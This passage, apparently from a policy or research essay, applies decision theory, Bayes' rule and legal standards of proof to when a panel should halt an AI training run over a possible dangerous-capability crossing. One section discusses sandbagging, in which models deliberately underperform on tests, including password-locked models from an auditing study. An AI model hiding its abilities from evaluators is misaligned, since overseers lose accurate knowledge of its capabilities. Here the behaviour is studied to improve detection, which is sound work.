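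Delay can also lead to more deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent 1% of those deaths, delaying it by a month would lead to about 50,000 more deaths, a loss of $500 billion at the same value per life. This equals the M for a pandemic that kills ten million people, so p* would be 50%. Lost growth adds to the total. World output is more than $100 trillion a year, so a one-month delay to a technology that raised output by 1% would cost roughly $100 billion.

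The philosopher Nick Bostrom develops the argument about lives in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will die without a great advance in medicine. If only the interests of existing people count, a considerable risk of catastrophe can be worth taking to get that advance sooner. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept much less risk, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing but a delay would not.

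In one version of the model in Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), AI raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but brings a 1% annual chance of extinction. If every doubling of income is equally valuable, people should use the AI for about 40 years and accept roughly a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra income loses its value faster as people get richer, they should stop after four or five years, at a total risk of about 4%. A large F based on growth alone therefore depends heavily on how much prosperous people gain from becoming richer. Longer lives are a stronger reason to accept risk, because they are worth more to people who are already rich.

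These arguments concern AI progress as a whole, whereas a panel usually halts one training run. The month's delay causes 50,000 deaths only if nobody else would have made the same medical advances in the meantime. If rivals would have made them a day later than the halted developer, the halt causes about 1,600 deaths. With rivals that close, the halt would also avert a smaller share of a disaster. Drafters should therefore make the same assumption about rivals when they estimate F and M. If they assume that rivals would quickly supply the missing benefits but would not create the same dangers, they will set p* too low, and if they assume the opposite, they will set it too high.

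A halt that covered every leading developer would raise the cost of both a false halt and a missed crossing, since it would delay more benefits and avert more harm. Nolan reports that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in 2026 to help build a mechanism that could slow the whole frontier. With such a mechanism, a developer that halted would lose little ground to rivals, but each false halt would delay medicine and growth more.

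### Does an enormous M force a halt on almost no evidence?

A standard of one in 40,000 looks absurd to many people. No panel can distinguish that probability from one in a million, so the laboratory would have to halt whenever anyone raised a concern. Critics object that a formula cannot be a good guide to policy if anyone can use it to justify a permanent ban by imagining a bad enough disaster.

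One reply is to cap the loss, so that the drafters count no disaster as worse than, say, $100 trillion, or about a year of world output. In the extinction example, M would then be $50 billion and p* would be 2%, which a panel could at least try to apply. However, the choice of cap largely determines p*, and a cap of $10 trillion would give 17%. A cap also treats a pandemic that kills ten million people as no better than extinction. It is a reasonable limit on how far a panel may rely on speculative numbers, but it does not show that the uncapped loss was wrong.

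Another reply is to count catastrophic outcomes on both sides. Halting might also lead to extinction, for instance if a more reckless developer took the lead. If halting raised the chance of extinction by even a tenth as much as continuing with a dangerous model would, F would be enormous too. Lost trust has a similar effect. If each false halt adds 5% of M to F by making people ignore later alarms, p* cannot fall below 0.05/1.05, or about 5%, however large M becomes. But this reply doesn't guarantee a moderate standard, because halting may turn out to be much less risky than continuing.

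The most useful reply is to examine the averted share, because this replaces a question about the value of humanity with one about what the halt would do. Extinction adds to M only if halting this training run would make it less likely. Someone who fears that an AI built anywhere could end civilisation has to explain how stopping one laboratory for a month would help. There may be a good answer, such as time to install a safeguard that every developer would then copy. Without one, the possibility of extinction doesn't justify a low standard of proof.

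Sometimes M will still be very large after all three adjustments. A low standard is then correct, and the drafters should look for ways to reduce the losses from halts. OpenAI and Anthropic kept much of their other work going during their pauses, so they must have lost far less than if they had stopped all research.

### Asking people what errors cost

Since M and F depend so much on values, drafters might prefer to ask the people affected. Studies of other decisions suggest that the answers will vary with who is asked. Jellema describes research in which Nicholas Scurich and Richard John asked former patients and psychiatrists about the use of restraints in psychiatric hospitals. The typical former patient thought one unnecessary restraint was as bad as 141 failures to restrain someone who needed it, while the typical psychiatrist thought one such failure was as bad as seven unnecessary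 restraints.

If those ratios measure the extra loss from each error, the former patients would allow restraint only above a 99% probability that it was needed, while the psychiatrists would allow it above 12.5%. Each group gave more weight to the error it was more likely to suffer. AI developers and the public might differ in the same way, because a developer bears much of the loss from a false halt, while the public would bear most of the harm from a disaster.

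Averaging people's answers may not help. In other studies that Jellema cites, Douglas Mossman and colleagues asked people to compare a knife attack with psychiatric hospital stays of various lengths. The answers differed so widely that an average would have been misleading. Jellema concludes that there is no social consensus on these costs for researchers to discover.

People may also be inconsistent with themselves. *The civil standard of proof* (Schweizer, 2013) used three methods to find the standard that Swiss judges and their legal clerks apply in civil cases. Swiss law requires the judge's full conviction, a much higher standard than preponderance of the evidence. When 160 judges and clerks were asked directly what probability this meant, their median answer was 91%.

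Schweizer then asked about costs, mostly with different people. At a seminar, 47 judges, clerks and conciliation officers imagined that a donor had given them 100,000 Swiss francs to spend on preventing the four possible outcomes of a dispute over an unpaid loan. Because the total was fixed, they only had to decide how to divide the money, not what an error cost in absolute terms. Almost three-quarters put half the money towards preventing each error and nothing towards preventing correct decisions. The average amounts implied a standard of proof of 51%.

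In the third method, participants read about a disputed loan, stated how strongly they believed the lender, and said whether they would order repayment. Someone who was 63% convinced was as likely to order it as to refuse. The judges and clerks may have been reciting the official standard when they said 91%. However, the 63% comes from a single invented case, and it rose to 86% when the alleged borrower sued for a declaration that he owed nothing. Schweizer had no fully convincing explanation for the difference.

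Drafters of a halting agreement could use the exercise with the donor's money. Before anyone calculated a standard of proof, each delegation would divide a fixed sum among preventing false halts, preventing missed crossings and bringing about the two correct outcomes. The delegations could also decide invented disputes to see whether their decisions matched their stated costs.

Schweizer also found that people who disliked losses more needed more persuading to order repayment, apparently because the order would take money from the borrower. A panel could similarly demand too much evidence for a halt because stopping a run feels like taking something from the developer. Schweizer points out that the lender had also lost money when he made the loan, so there is no good reason to measure losses only from when the case began. Likewise, a panel should count the costs of stopping and of continuing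 in full, rather than treat continued training as the natural state of affairs.

### Jellema's preventive detention example

Jellema proposes setting a standard without a consensus on costs by using reflective equilibrium, a philosophical method of adjusting general principles and particular judgments until they agree. The decision-maker lists the costs and benefits of each outcome, gives the outcomes relative values, calculates the standard, and asks whether it is reasonable. If it is not, the decision-maker checks whether the costs or values need changing.

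Jellema applies this method to his imaginary law on detaining repeat violent offenders for up to two years. He lists costs such as stigma and lost liberty for the detained person and injury to a future victim, along with benefits such as deterrence. He then assigns 0 to the best outcome and −1 to the worst.

| Outcome | First value | Revised value |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless person left free | 0 | 0 |
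| Dangerous person detained | −0.05 | −0.35 |
| Harmless person detained | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| Dangerous person left free | −1 | −1 |
| **Resulting standard** | **about 10%** | **about 50%** |

With the first set of values, detaining a harmless person loses 0.1 compared with leaving that person free, and releasing a dangerous person loses 0.95 compared with detention. The standard of proof is then 0.1/(0.1 + 0.95), or about 10%. Jellema rejects this standard because it would allow detention on the slightest suggestion of danger. He replaces the tenfold ratio, which came from comparing a killing with three days in hospital, and the standard rises to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.65), or 52%.

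The correction was sound, because two years of detention are much worse than three days in hospital, and most assaults are much less serious than killings. Both facts would have been good reasons to change the values even if the first answer had been 50%.

The size of the correction is harder to defend. Jellema had already proposed a standard of around 50% before he assigned any values, and the only support he gives for the figure of −0.7 is his judgment that wrongful detention is only slightly less bad than wrongful release. Values of −0.5 for detaining a harmless person and −0.25 for detaining a dangerous one would fit the same criticism of the old ratio, and they give a standard of 40%. He also mentions in a footnote that courts usually review detention regularly, which shortens wrongful detentions and makes them less harmful, but he leaves this out of the calculation, where it would have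 lowered the standard.

Jellema's defence is that anyone who dislikes the result can now see and challenge the assumptions. That is an advantage over a standard that rests on an unexplained feeling. But the 50% figure is still not independent evidence, because the feeling that 10% was too low helped to produce it.

The same method is riskier for AI halts. People have strong, long-considered views about locking up someone who has not committed a new crime, and those views may reflect costs that a first list leaves out. Almost nobody has a considered view about whether training should stop at a 10% or a 40% probability of a crossing, so a surprising result is only weak evidence that the costs are wrong.

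Drafters can make it harder to adjust the cost estimates to reach a preferred standard. They could have people who do not know the resulting standard revise the estimates, and require a reason for each change that would hold whichever way the change moved p*. They should also look for omissions in both estimates. A government that raises F because it forgot to count delayed medicine should check whether it also forgot any victims when it estimated M.

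### When states disagree about the costs

No procedure will make every state arrive at the same figures. Suppose the state that hosts the leading developer would lose $4 billion from a false halt and $1 billion from a missed crossing, so it wants a standard of 80%. A neighbouring state with no large AI companies would lose $1 billion from a false halt and $4 billion from a missed crossing, so it wants 20%. Together they would lose $5 billion from either error, so the standard that minimises their combined expected loss is 50%.

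In that example, adding the costs happens to give the same standard as averaging 80% and 20%. If the neighbour stood to lose $49 billion from a missed crossing, it would want a standard of 2%. The average of the two states' standards would then be 41%, while their combined costs of $5 billion for a false halt and $50 billion for a missed crossing would give 9%. Negotiators should therefore bargain over the costs before they bargain over the standard.

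Adding up the states' costs lets a state move the standard towards its own preference by inflating its figures. Independent experts could estimate the factual parts, such as the price of idle computing or the share of a loss that a halt would avert. The states would then negotiate only over values, such as how to weigh lives lost through delay against lives lost in a disaster.

The states could also share the cost of false halts. If the neighbour agreed to pay $3 billion of the host's $4 billion loss from each false halt, a false halt and a missed crossing would each cost the host $1 billion and the neighbour $4 billion. Both would then want a 50% standard, even though neither had changed its mind about the dangers of AI.

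## From test results to a probability that the threshold was crossed

After the drafters settle the costs of the two errors, the panel still needs a probability to compare with p*. In the hypothetical laboratory, nine experts looked at the same two test results and gave probabilities from 30% to 85% that the threshold was crossed. They can find where they disagree by using Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability. The calculation depends on how often each test is wrong, which almost nobody has measured for dangerous AI capabilities.

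### Bayes' rule

A prior probability is how likely a crossing seems before a test, and a posterior probability is how likely it seems afterwards. The panel might base its prior on how many similar models had already crossed the threshold. A test's sensitivity is the probability of a positive result if the model has crossed, and its false-positive rate is the probability of a positive result if it has not.

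Suppose the prior is 10%, the sensitivity is 80% and the false-positive rate is 10%. Of 1,000 such models, 100 have crossed, and the test flags 80 of them. It also flags 90 of the 900 that have not crossed. So 80 of the 170 flagged models have crossed, or 47%. Of the 830 models it does not flag, 20 have crossed, or 2.4%.

The probability is only 47% after a positive result from a fairly accurate test because most models have not crossed the threshold, and false positives among them add up. *Apples and Oranges* (Kaye, 1987) discusses a similar case, in which the psychologist David Raskin reported "confidence" of 77% to 92% in polygraph tests of criminal suspects. Those figures were posterior probabilities, so they depended on how many of the suspects were lying as well as on the accuracy of the test. They would have been lower for a more honest group.

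The calculation is shorter with odds:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a result is if the threshold was crossed than if it was not. For a positive result it is 0.8/0.1, or 8, and for a negative one it is 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. A 10% prior means odds of 1 to 9. A positive result changes these odds to 8 to 9, a probability of 47%, and a negative result changes them to 0.22 to 9, a probability of 2.4%.

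Likelihood ratios can also show disagreements that are not visible in the final probabilities. An expert who moved from 10% before the laboratory's tests to 60% afterwards must have considered the results 13.5 times as probable if the model had crossed the threshold as if it had not. An expert who moved from 30% to 60% needed a ratio of only 3.5. Both now say 60%, but they judge the tests very differently and may disagree about the next result. Panel members should write down their priors before they see any results, since otherwise the same results may influence both the prior and the likelihood ratio.

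### The likelihood ratio that justifies a halt

Halting is no worse than continuing when the odds of a crossing are at least F/M. Taroni and colleagues replace those odds with the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Rearranging gives the halt rule in a form that applies directly to a test result:

likelihood ratio ≥ (F/M) × (1 − prior)/prior.

The table applies it to the same test, with a 10% prior and three different pairs of costs.

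| Costs | p* | Required likelihood ratio | After a positive result (47%) | After a negative result (2.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M = 9F | 10% | 1 | Halt | Continue |
| M = 99F | 1% | 0.09 | Halt | Halt |
| F = 9M | 90% | 81 | Continue | Continue |

A single test result determines whether training halts only when M = 9F. When M = 99F, training halts even after a negative result, because the probability is still 2.4%, above the 1% threshold. A second independent negative result would reduce it to about 0.5%, and training could continue. When F = 9M, the threshold is 90%, so a halt requires three independent positive results. Two have a combined likelihood ratio of 8 × 8, or 64, which gives a probability of 88%. Three have a ratio of 512, which gives 98%.

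The panel members may not need to agree on a prior. In the hypothetical laboratory, a missed crossing is four times as bad as a false halt. Anyone whose prior was above 3% should therefore want to halt after a positive result from this test, but only someone whose prior was above 53% should want to halt after a negative one. Members whose priors lie between those figures can agree in advance to follow the test, provided they agree about its error rates.

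*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) derives the same rule for releasing a model. Suppose a regulator thinks an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and starts with even odds that the model is unsafe. To approve the release, the regulator needs a test result that is at least 100 times as probable from an acceptable model as from an unsafe one. If an unsafe model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts and an acceptable model to 0.5%, the test needs at least 915 prompts, even if none of the answers is harmful. If the rates are 0.01% and 0.005%, it needs at least 92,097. AdvBench, a widely used test, has 520 prompts.

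Sensitivity alone is a poor measure of how informative a test is. In one of Kaur's examples, a test draws harmful output from 90% of unsafe models and also from 90% of acceptable ones. Its likelihood ratio is 1, so its results should not change the estimated probability that a model is unsafe.

### What research shows about test errors

No developer or testing body appears to have published both the sensitivity and the false-positive rate of a test for a dangerous capability. Kaur explains that evaluators could measure sensitivity by running the test on a reference model known to have the capability. Laboratories often build such models, but they almost never report how often their tests detect the capability. The false-positive rate is harder to measure, because evaluators would need models they know are below the threshold.

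Nobody can safely test directly whether an AI would help someone build a biological weapon. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that evaluators cannot watch an amateur try to build one with AI, so they use substitutes such as a multiple-choice test about making a pathogen. Companies often keep their tests private, which makes it difficult for outsiders to verify a crossing, as Anterola and colleagues point out. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

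Tests can miss a capability because they limit how much computing a model can use. Many evaluations stop a model after it has processed a fixed number of tokens, which are short pieces of text. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) raised those limits on its own cybersecurity tests and found that models solved about 8% of the tasks only when they could use ten million tokens or more. One simulated attack on a company network would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

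*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared up to twelve models on seven sets of tasks and found that a fixed limit on inference compute can increasingly understate what newer models can do. A test that was sensitive enough for last year's models could therefore miss a crossing if the same test is used this year.

Written biology tests may have the opposite fault. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5% to over 17%. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial in a physical laboratory, had less clear results. AI helped novices grow cells faster and with fewer attempts, but those who used it more did not perform better. The study concludes that high scores on knowledge tests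 may overstate how much a model helps with laboratory work. The AI laboratory's charter concerns practical help, so its written test probably has a higher false-positive rate than its volunteer trial. However, the models in the trial dated from mid-2025, and current ones may be more useful for laboratory work.

Even the format of the questions can affect the result. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that switching between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions changed measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points. That study measured how safely models behave rather than what they can do, but a similar shift in a capability test could move a model across the pass mark.

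Until someone measures the error rates, the panel has to estimate them, and the resulting probability can depend heavily on the estimates. With the same 10% prior and 80% sensitivity, a positive result gives a probability of 82% if the false-positive rate is 2%, but only 23% if it is 30%. A 50% standard would halt training only in the first case. The panel should therefore repeat its calculation with the highest and lowest error rates it finds plausible. A charter that covers several dangers also needs separate estimates for each, since the chance of detection varies with the level of danger, as *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) assumes in its model of testing.

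### Why repeated tests add less than they seem to

The 98% figure after three positive results depends on the tests' errors being independent, so that one false positive does not make another more likely. Errors in repeated tests of one model are rarely independent. If the laboratory's volunteers succeeded mainly because they had such good equipment, a second trial with the same equipment would probably produce the same misleading result.

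Suppose half of the test's false positives come from a flaw like this, which affects every repetition, and the other half occur independently. A second positive result then raises the probability of a crossing to 57%, not 88%. A third lowers it to 53%, because the flaw produces a positive result every time, whereas a model that has really crossed tests negative one time in five. No unbroken run of positive results, however long, would raise the probability to a laboratory's p* of 90%.

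Questions within a single test can also share errors, especially when the test's designers write many of them from one template. Kaur calculates that if each template produces 25 questions and the answers have a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of questions is about 29% of the actual number, so a 520-question test is equivalent to about 150 independent questions. Kaur also warns against counting each prompt as a separate trial when an expert tries to draw out a dangerous ability. An expert who tries a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last reply, has run one trial. An independent repetition would start over with a different operator or from a different random starting point.

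A second test therefore adds most when it could not fail for the same reason as the first. The laboratory would learn more from a trial at another site, run by another team and covering the release of the weapon, than from repeating its original trial with twenty more volunteers. Outside checks seem to be uncommon in related research. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a pilot survey of ten AI alignment papers, none of which cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Because the sample was small, the true share could be as high as 28%, and Navaie coded the papers alone.

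### Models that underperform on purpose

One panel member worried that the model had recognised the test and deliberately done badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that a model that has crossed the threshold would hide its ability in every test. The test's sensitivity then falls from 80% to 60%, and the probability of a crossing after a negative result is 4.7% instead of 2.4%.

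Further negative results barely lower the probability, because a model that hides its ability once will hide it again. However many the panel collects, the probability never falls below about 3.7%. When M = 99F, two negative results were enough to let training continue if models did not sandbag, but no number is enough with this much suspicion of sandbagging. A positive result is still informative because hiding an ability cannot produce one. It raises the probability to 40%, compared with 47% without sandbagging.

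Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether evaluators could detect sandbagging. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. A second team tried to identify those two using transcripts, varied prompts and measurements of the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly flagging all three that were not sandbagging. When the team could also train the models, it classified two of the five correctly. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models, including five from a practice round, and one team of testers are too few to estimate error rates, so the panel should not put these results into Bayes' rule.

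More hopefully, the study found that training on one correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. The same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This ambiguity matters less to a panel deciding on a halt, because the panel needs to know what the model can do rather than whether it was sandbagging. The panel would still have to judge whether the extra training had revealed the dangerous ability or taught it. Taylor and colleagues also caution that models trained to respond to a password may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag without having been trained to.

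### Neil Cohen and David Kaye on thin evidence

Two experts can both put the probability of a crossing at 10% even if one has a lot of data and the other has very little. For such cases, Neil Cohen proposed in 1985 considering confidence as well as probability. As Kaye describes the proposal, a claim would meet the standard only if the entire confidence interval around its estimated probability were above the required probability. A confidence interval is a range calculated from a sample by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, such as 95%.

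In Cohen's example, a supplier sues a customer over a computer chip that never arrived. To win, the supplier has to show that the chip worked. Of 100 chips tested from the same batch, 51 work, so the best estimate of the probability that the missing chip worked is 51%, just above the civil standard. However, the 95% interval starts at 42.8%, which is below that standard, so the supplier loses under Cohen's rule.

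Kaye objects that the 95% describes how often the method succeeds over many samples, not the probability that the true value lies within this particular interval, so the court cannot use it as a measure of how sure to be. Cohen also proposed choosing the confidence level so that a deserving supplier and a deserving customer would be equally likely to lose. Kaye replies that the standard of proof should depend on the costs of the errors, not on equalising those risks.

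In a simplified version of the case, the court has to decide which of two machines made the batch. Half of the poorer machine's chips work, compared with 60% of the better machine's, and the poorer machine makes twice as many batches. A court that always chose the machine more likely to have made the batch would be wrong 14% of the time. It would be wrong 15% of the time if it chose the better machine only when the 95% interval was entirely above one half, and 16% of the time with Cohen's preferred confidence level. These differences are small, but if the two kinds of error are equally bad, the court has no reason to accept any extra errors.

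Cohen's rule could cost much more when applied to a halt. Suppose the laboratory's panel estimates a 30% probability of a crossing, with a range from 5% to 55%, and p* is 20%. If the charter required the whole range to be above 20%, training would continue, with an expected loss of $12 billion, compared with $7 billion for halting. If the burden were on the side seeking to continue, training would stop, because part of the same range is above 20%. Thin evidence would therefore favour the side without the burden of proof.

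Cohen was still right that thin evidence matters, but it matters most when the panel can learn more before it decides. Suppose a missed crossing costs $90 billion and a false halt costs $10 billion, so p* is 10%. One panel has a firm estimate of 10%, based on a long record of similar models. The other thinks 1% and 19% are equally likely to be right, depending on whether the volunteers in its trial had practised the procedure before. If both panels have to decide immediately, each has an expected loss of $9 billion whether it halts or continues.

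The second panel would do better to ask the volunteers before deciding. If their answers imply a 1% probability of a crossing, it should continue training, with an expected loss of $0.9 billion. If they imply 19%, it should halt, with an expected loss of $8.1 billion. The average is $4.5 billion, compared with $9 billion if the panel decides without asking, so the inquiry is worth up to $4.5 billion. A short halt might provide the time for it. The first panel has no comparable question to ask. The second panel's inquiry would be worth nothing if p* were 20%, because training should then continue at either 1% or 19%.

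Kaye favours this kind of solution, in which gathering more evidence is one of the available decisions, though he acknowledges that nobody had fully worked it out. In *Do We Need a Calculus of Weight to Understand Proof*, a reply to the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, he also argues that courts do not need a separate measure of how complete the evidence is, because they can adjust the probability to account for gaps. For example, if a developer could easily have run a decisive test and chose not to, the panel can count that as evidence of a crossing.

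### When the panel cannot agree on a probability

Sometimes the members' estimates will remain on both sides of p*, or some members will refuse to give a number. For these cases, a charter could specify minimax regret, a rule that requires no probabilities. Regret is the difference between the loss from a decision and the loss from the best decision in hindsight. The rule chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

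The panel's regret is at most F if it halts training and at most M if it continues. If it must choose one or the other, it therefore minimizes its largest possible regret by halting whenever M exceeds F. If it could also decide by lottery, it would do so by halting with probability M/(F + M). For the laboratory, an 80% chance of a halt would reduce the largest expected regret from $10 billion to $8 billion, but few governments would accept deciding by lottery.

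The most serious objection to minimax regret is that it does not use the evidence. Its simple form gives the same answer as assuming a 50% probability of a crossing in every dispute. With the laboratory's costs, it would halt training even if all nine experts put the probability at 1%. At that probability, halting has an expected loss of $9.9 billion, compared with $0.4 billion for continuing.

Minimizing the largest regret can also make the choice depend on an option that is itself rejected. Suppose a false halt costs $10 billion and a missed crossing costs $12 billion, so this rule favors halting. An engineer then proposes speeding up the run, which would be $5 billion better than ordinary training if the model has not crossed the threshold, but $20 billion worse than halting if it has. The largest regret from halting rises to $15 billion, because speeding up would be the best decision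 if the model has not crossed. The largest regret from continuing at the normal pace is still $12 billion, and the largest from speeding up is $20 billion, so the rule switches from halting to continuing at the normal pace. Comparing expected losses avoids this problem, because adding an option does not change the expected loss of the others.

A panel that can agree on a range of probabilities can still use the evidence. The expected loss from continuing exceeds that from halting by (F + M)(p − p*), so the worst case for continuing is at the top of the range and the worst case for halting is at the bottom. These are equally bad when p* is the midpoint of the range, so under minimax regret, training halts when the midpoint is above p*. The laboratory's panel gave answers from 30% to 85%, with a midpoint of 57.5%, so training halts under a 20% or a 50% standard. If the answers ran from 1% to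 5%, training would continue under either.

The midpoint depends only on the highest and lowest answers, so one member with an extreme answer can move it a long way. If the member who said 30% said 0% instead, the midpoint would fall to 42.5%, and training would continue under a 50% standard. Dropping the highest and lowest answers before taking the midpoint would make it harder for one member to change the result, but it could discard the answer of the one expert who had noticed something the others missed.

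## How the length of a halt changes the standard

The laboratory's panel can choose how long a halt lasts as well as whether to order one. A false halt does far less harm if it ends after a week than if it ends after a year. The panel can therefore order a short halt on weaker evidence than it would need for a long one, provided the short halt achieves something.

### The cost of each week

Suppose a false halt costs 1 unit per week and a missed crossing costs 100 units. For a one-week halt, F is 1 and p* is 1/(1 + 100), or about 1%.

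| Length of halt | F | p* if the halt averts the whole loss | p* if the loss averted grows with the length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1 | 1% | 34% |
| 12 weeks | 12 | 11% | 34% |
| 52 weeks | 52 | 34% | 34% |

The 1% figure assumes that a one-week halt averts the whole loss of 100. A halt that short can do so only if it leads to a better decision, such as when a test reveals a crossing and the panel then orders a longer halt.

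The last column shows what happens if a year-long halt averts all 100 units and shorter halts avert proportionally less. A one-week halt then averts only about 2 units. Since F and M shrink in the same proportion, the standard stays at 34%. A charter shouldn't set a low standard for short halts merely because they are short.

### A week of testing

Suppose the panel puts the probability of a crossing at 5%. Its evaluators can run a one-week test that detects 90% of crossings and wrongly flags 5% of models that have not crossed. If the result is positive, the panel will halt training for a further year.

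| Decision | Calculation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Continue training | 0.05 × 100 | 5.0 |
| Halt for a year immediately | 0.95 × 52 | 49.4 |
| Halt for a week and test | 1 + (0.95 × 0.05 × 52) + (0.05 × 0.10 × 100) | 4.0 |

The week of testing costs 1 unit whether or not the model has crossed, because any year-long halt starts after it. On average, false positives add about 2.5 units and missed crossings add 0.5. By Bayes' rule, a positive result raises the probability of a crossing from 5% to 49%, which is above the 34% standard for a year-long halt. A negative result lowers it to 0.6%.

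Testing is worthwhile only if the result could change the decision. If the test wrongly flagged 10% of models instead of 5%, a positive result would raise the probability to only 32%. The panel would then let training continue after either result, and the week would be wasted.

With the original test, halting for a week has the lowest expected loss when the probability of a crossing is between about 4% and 81%. Below that range, the laboratory's panel should let training continue, and above it, the panel should order the year-long halt at once. At the panel's estimate of 60%, the expected loss is 8 units with a week of testing, 21 with an immediate year-long halt and 60 with continued training.

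The laboratory could also run the test while training continues. This avoids the 1-unit loss from a week's halt, but some of the danger may become unavoidable before the result arrives, for instance if someone steals the model. If the danger builds up evenly over a year, another week of training puts about 2 units at risk. With a 5% prior, only 4.5% of disputes involve a crossing that the test would catch, so the added expected loss is less than 0.1 units and training should continue during the test.

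Stopping for the test is better if more than about 22 of the 100 units would be lost in that week. At a 60% probability of a crossing, that threshold falls to about 2 units. Continued training also makes the test result less useful, because it applies to last week's version of the model.

### The formula for preliminary injunctions

Judges face a similar choice when a plaintiff asks them to stop a defendant from doing something before a trial has settled who is right. The order is called a preliminary injunction, and it can last until the final judgment. In 1978 the legal scholar John Leubsdorf argued that judges should minimise the expected irreparable harm to the parties' legal rights. Harm is irreparable if the final judgment cannot make up for it. Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, turned this idea into a formula in his opinion for a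 divided federal appeals court. The judge should grant the injunction if

P × H_p > (1 − P) × H_d.

P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial. H_p is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses the injunction, and H_d is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge grants it. Rearranging the inequality gives P > H_d/(H_p + H_d), which has the same form as the halt rule. The side seeking a halt is in the plaintiff's position, so H_d corresponds to F and H_p to M.

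The case shows that a short order can do lasting damage. Hospital Products, which made surgical staplers, had ended its contract with its American distributor. On 19 June 1985 the trial judge issued a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that lasts only until the court can hear more evidence. Judge Swygert, who dissented on appeal, wrote that Hospital Products then dismissed its employees, and that a receiver took over within a week.

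A halt could also have a large upfront cost, for instance if a major customer cancelled its contract. Suppose a halt costs 10 units at the start plus 1 unit a week. If the halt averts the whole loss, p* for a one-week halt rises from 1% to 10%, while p* for a one-year halt rises only from 34% to 38%.

### Why judges and scholars resisted the formula

Posner wrote that the formula summarised factors that courts already considered and was "not offered as a new legal standard". Swygert replied that the majority had not put a number on any of its variables, and that injunctions depend on a judge's discretion. Soon afterwards, in *Lawson Products v. Avnet*, the same appeals court accepted the formula as a shorthand, but warned that it could give a false impression of precision and described the final decision as "in a real sense intuitive".

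Mullenix (1987), in *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure*, found that trial judges had trouble using the formula. One judge, ruling on a corporate takeover, could not measure the harm to either side and described the plaintiff's chance of winning only as "a long shot". Mullenix also saw a contradiction in the formula. Courts traditionally grant injunctions when money cannot compensate for the harm, so a plaintiff whose harm could be measured would not need one.

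That contradiction does not arise for halts, since nothing in a charter requires the harm to be unmeasurable. Finding numbers is still difficult, but a charter's drafters can spend months estimating the harms in one kind of dispute, while a judge may have days to estimate them for two unfamiliar companies. The *Lawson* court also complained that the formula determines whether to issue an order but not what kind, and that changing the order changes the harms. Both complaints apply fully to halts, because a panel that compares only a year-long halt with continued training may miss the better option of a week's testing.

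Brooks (2023) rejects the Leubsdorf-Posner approach, which he reports nearly all scholars have accepted. In his view, people's legal rights already reflect a weighing of the competing harms, so a judge who weighs them again replaces the law with personal policy views. Brooks would have judges consider how likely each side is to win and how much of each choice's effect would become irreversible before the final ruling.

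Suppose a prisoner asks a judge to delay an execution by a year, and the judge thinks the prisoner has a 40% chance of eventually winning. Brooks assumes that 5% of the effects of a delay would be irreversible by the end of the year, compared with 100% of the effects of an execution. The judge should grant the delay because 0.4 × 100% is greater than 0.6 × 5%.

The objection to reweighing harms is weak against a charter whose drafters set the costs themselves. Brooks's formula also treats the two possible mistakes as equally bad, which drafters have no reason to assume. But the formula is useful for short halts because it accounts for what becomes irreversible before the next decision, which determines whether training should continue during a test.

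Bray (2025), in *The Purpose of the Preliminary Injunction*, argues that American federal courts increasingly look only at who is likely to win the case, instead of also balancing the harms to each side. A panel that did the same would halt training only when a crossing was more likely than not, even if the halt lasted one day.

### Wald's test and its three answers

A panel that can order more tests needs a rule for when to stop testing. The standard method comes from Abraham Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945), which introduced a test with three possible outcomes after each new result. For the laboratory, these would be to halt, continue training or test again.

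The panel keeps a running likelihood ratio by multiplying together the ratios from each independent result. It halts training if the total reaches an upper boundary, lets training continue if the total falls to a lower one, and orders another test while the total is between them. If α is the acceptable chance of halting when there has been no crossing, and β is the acceptable chance of continuing when there has been one, the boundaries are approximately

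upper = (1 − β)/α and lower = β/(1 − α).

With α at 5% and β at 10%, the boundaries are 18 and about 0.11. Suppose each test is weak, detecting 60% of crossings and wrongly flagging 20% of other models. A positive result multiplies the total by 3 and a negative one halves it. Training halts after three straight positive results, which give 27, and continues after four straight negatives, which give 0.06. Mixed results take longer to reach a boundary. *A Simple Geometric Proof of the Optimality of the Sequential Probability Ratio* (2025) recounts that Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other method with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

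The laboratory should choose its boundaries based on costs rather than conventional error rates. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of sequential testing, defines loss in the usual way, as the cost of a wrong decision plus a fixed cost for each observation. The table applies this measure to the earlier example, assuming that the panel can order one more week-long test.

| Costs | Test if the probability is above | Halt for the full period without testing if it is above |
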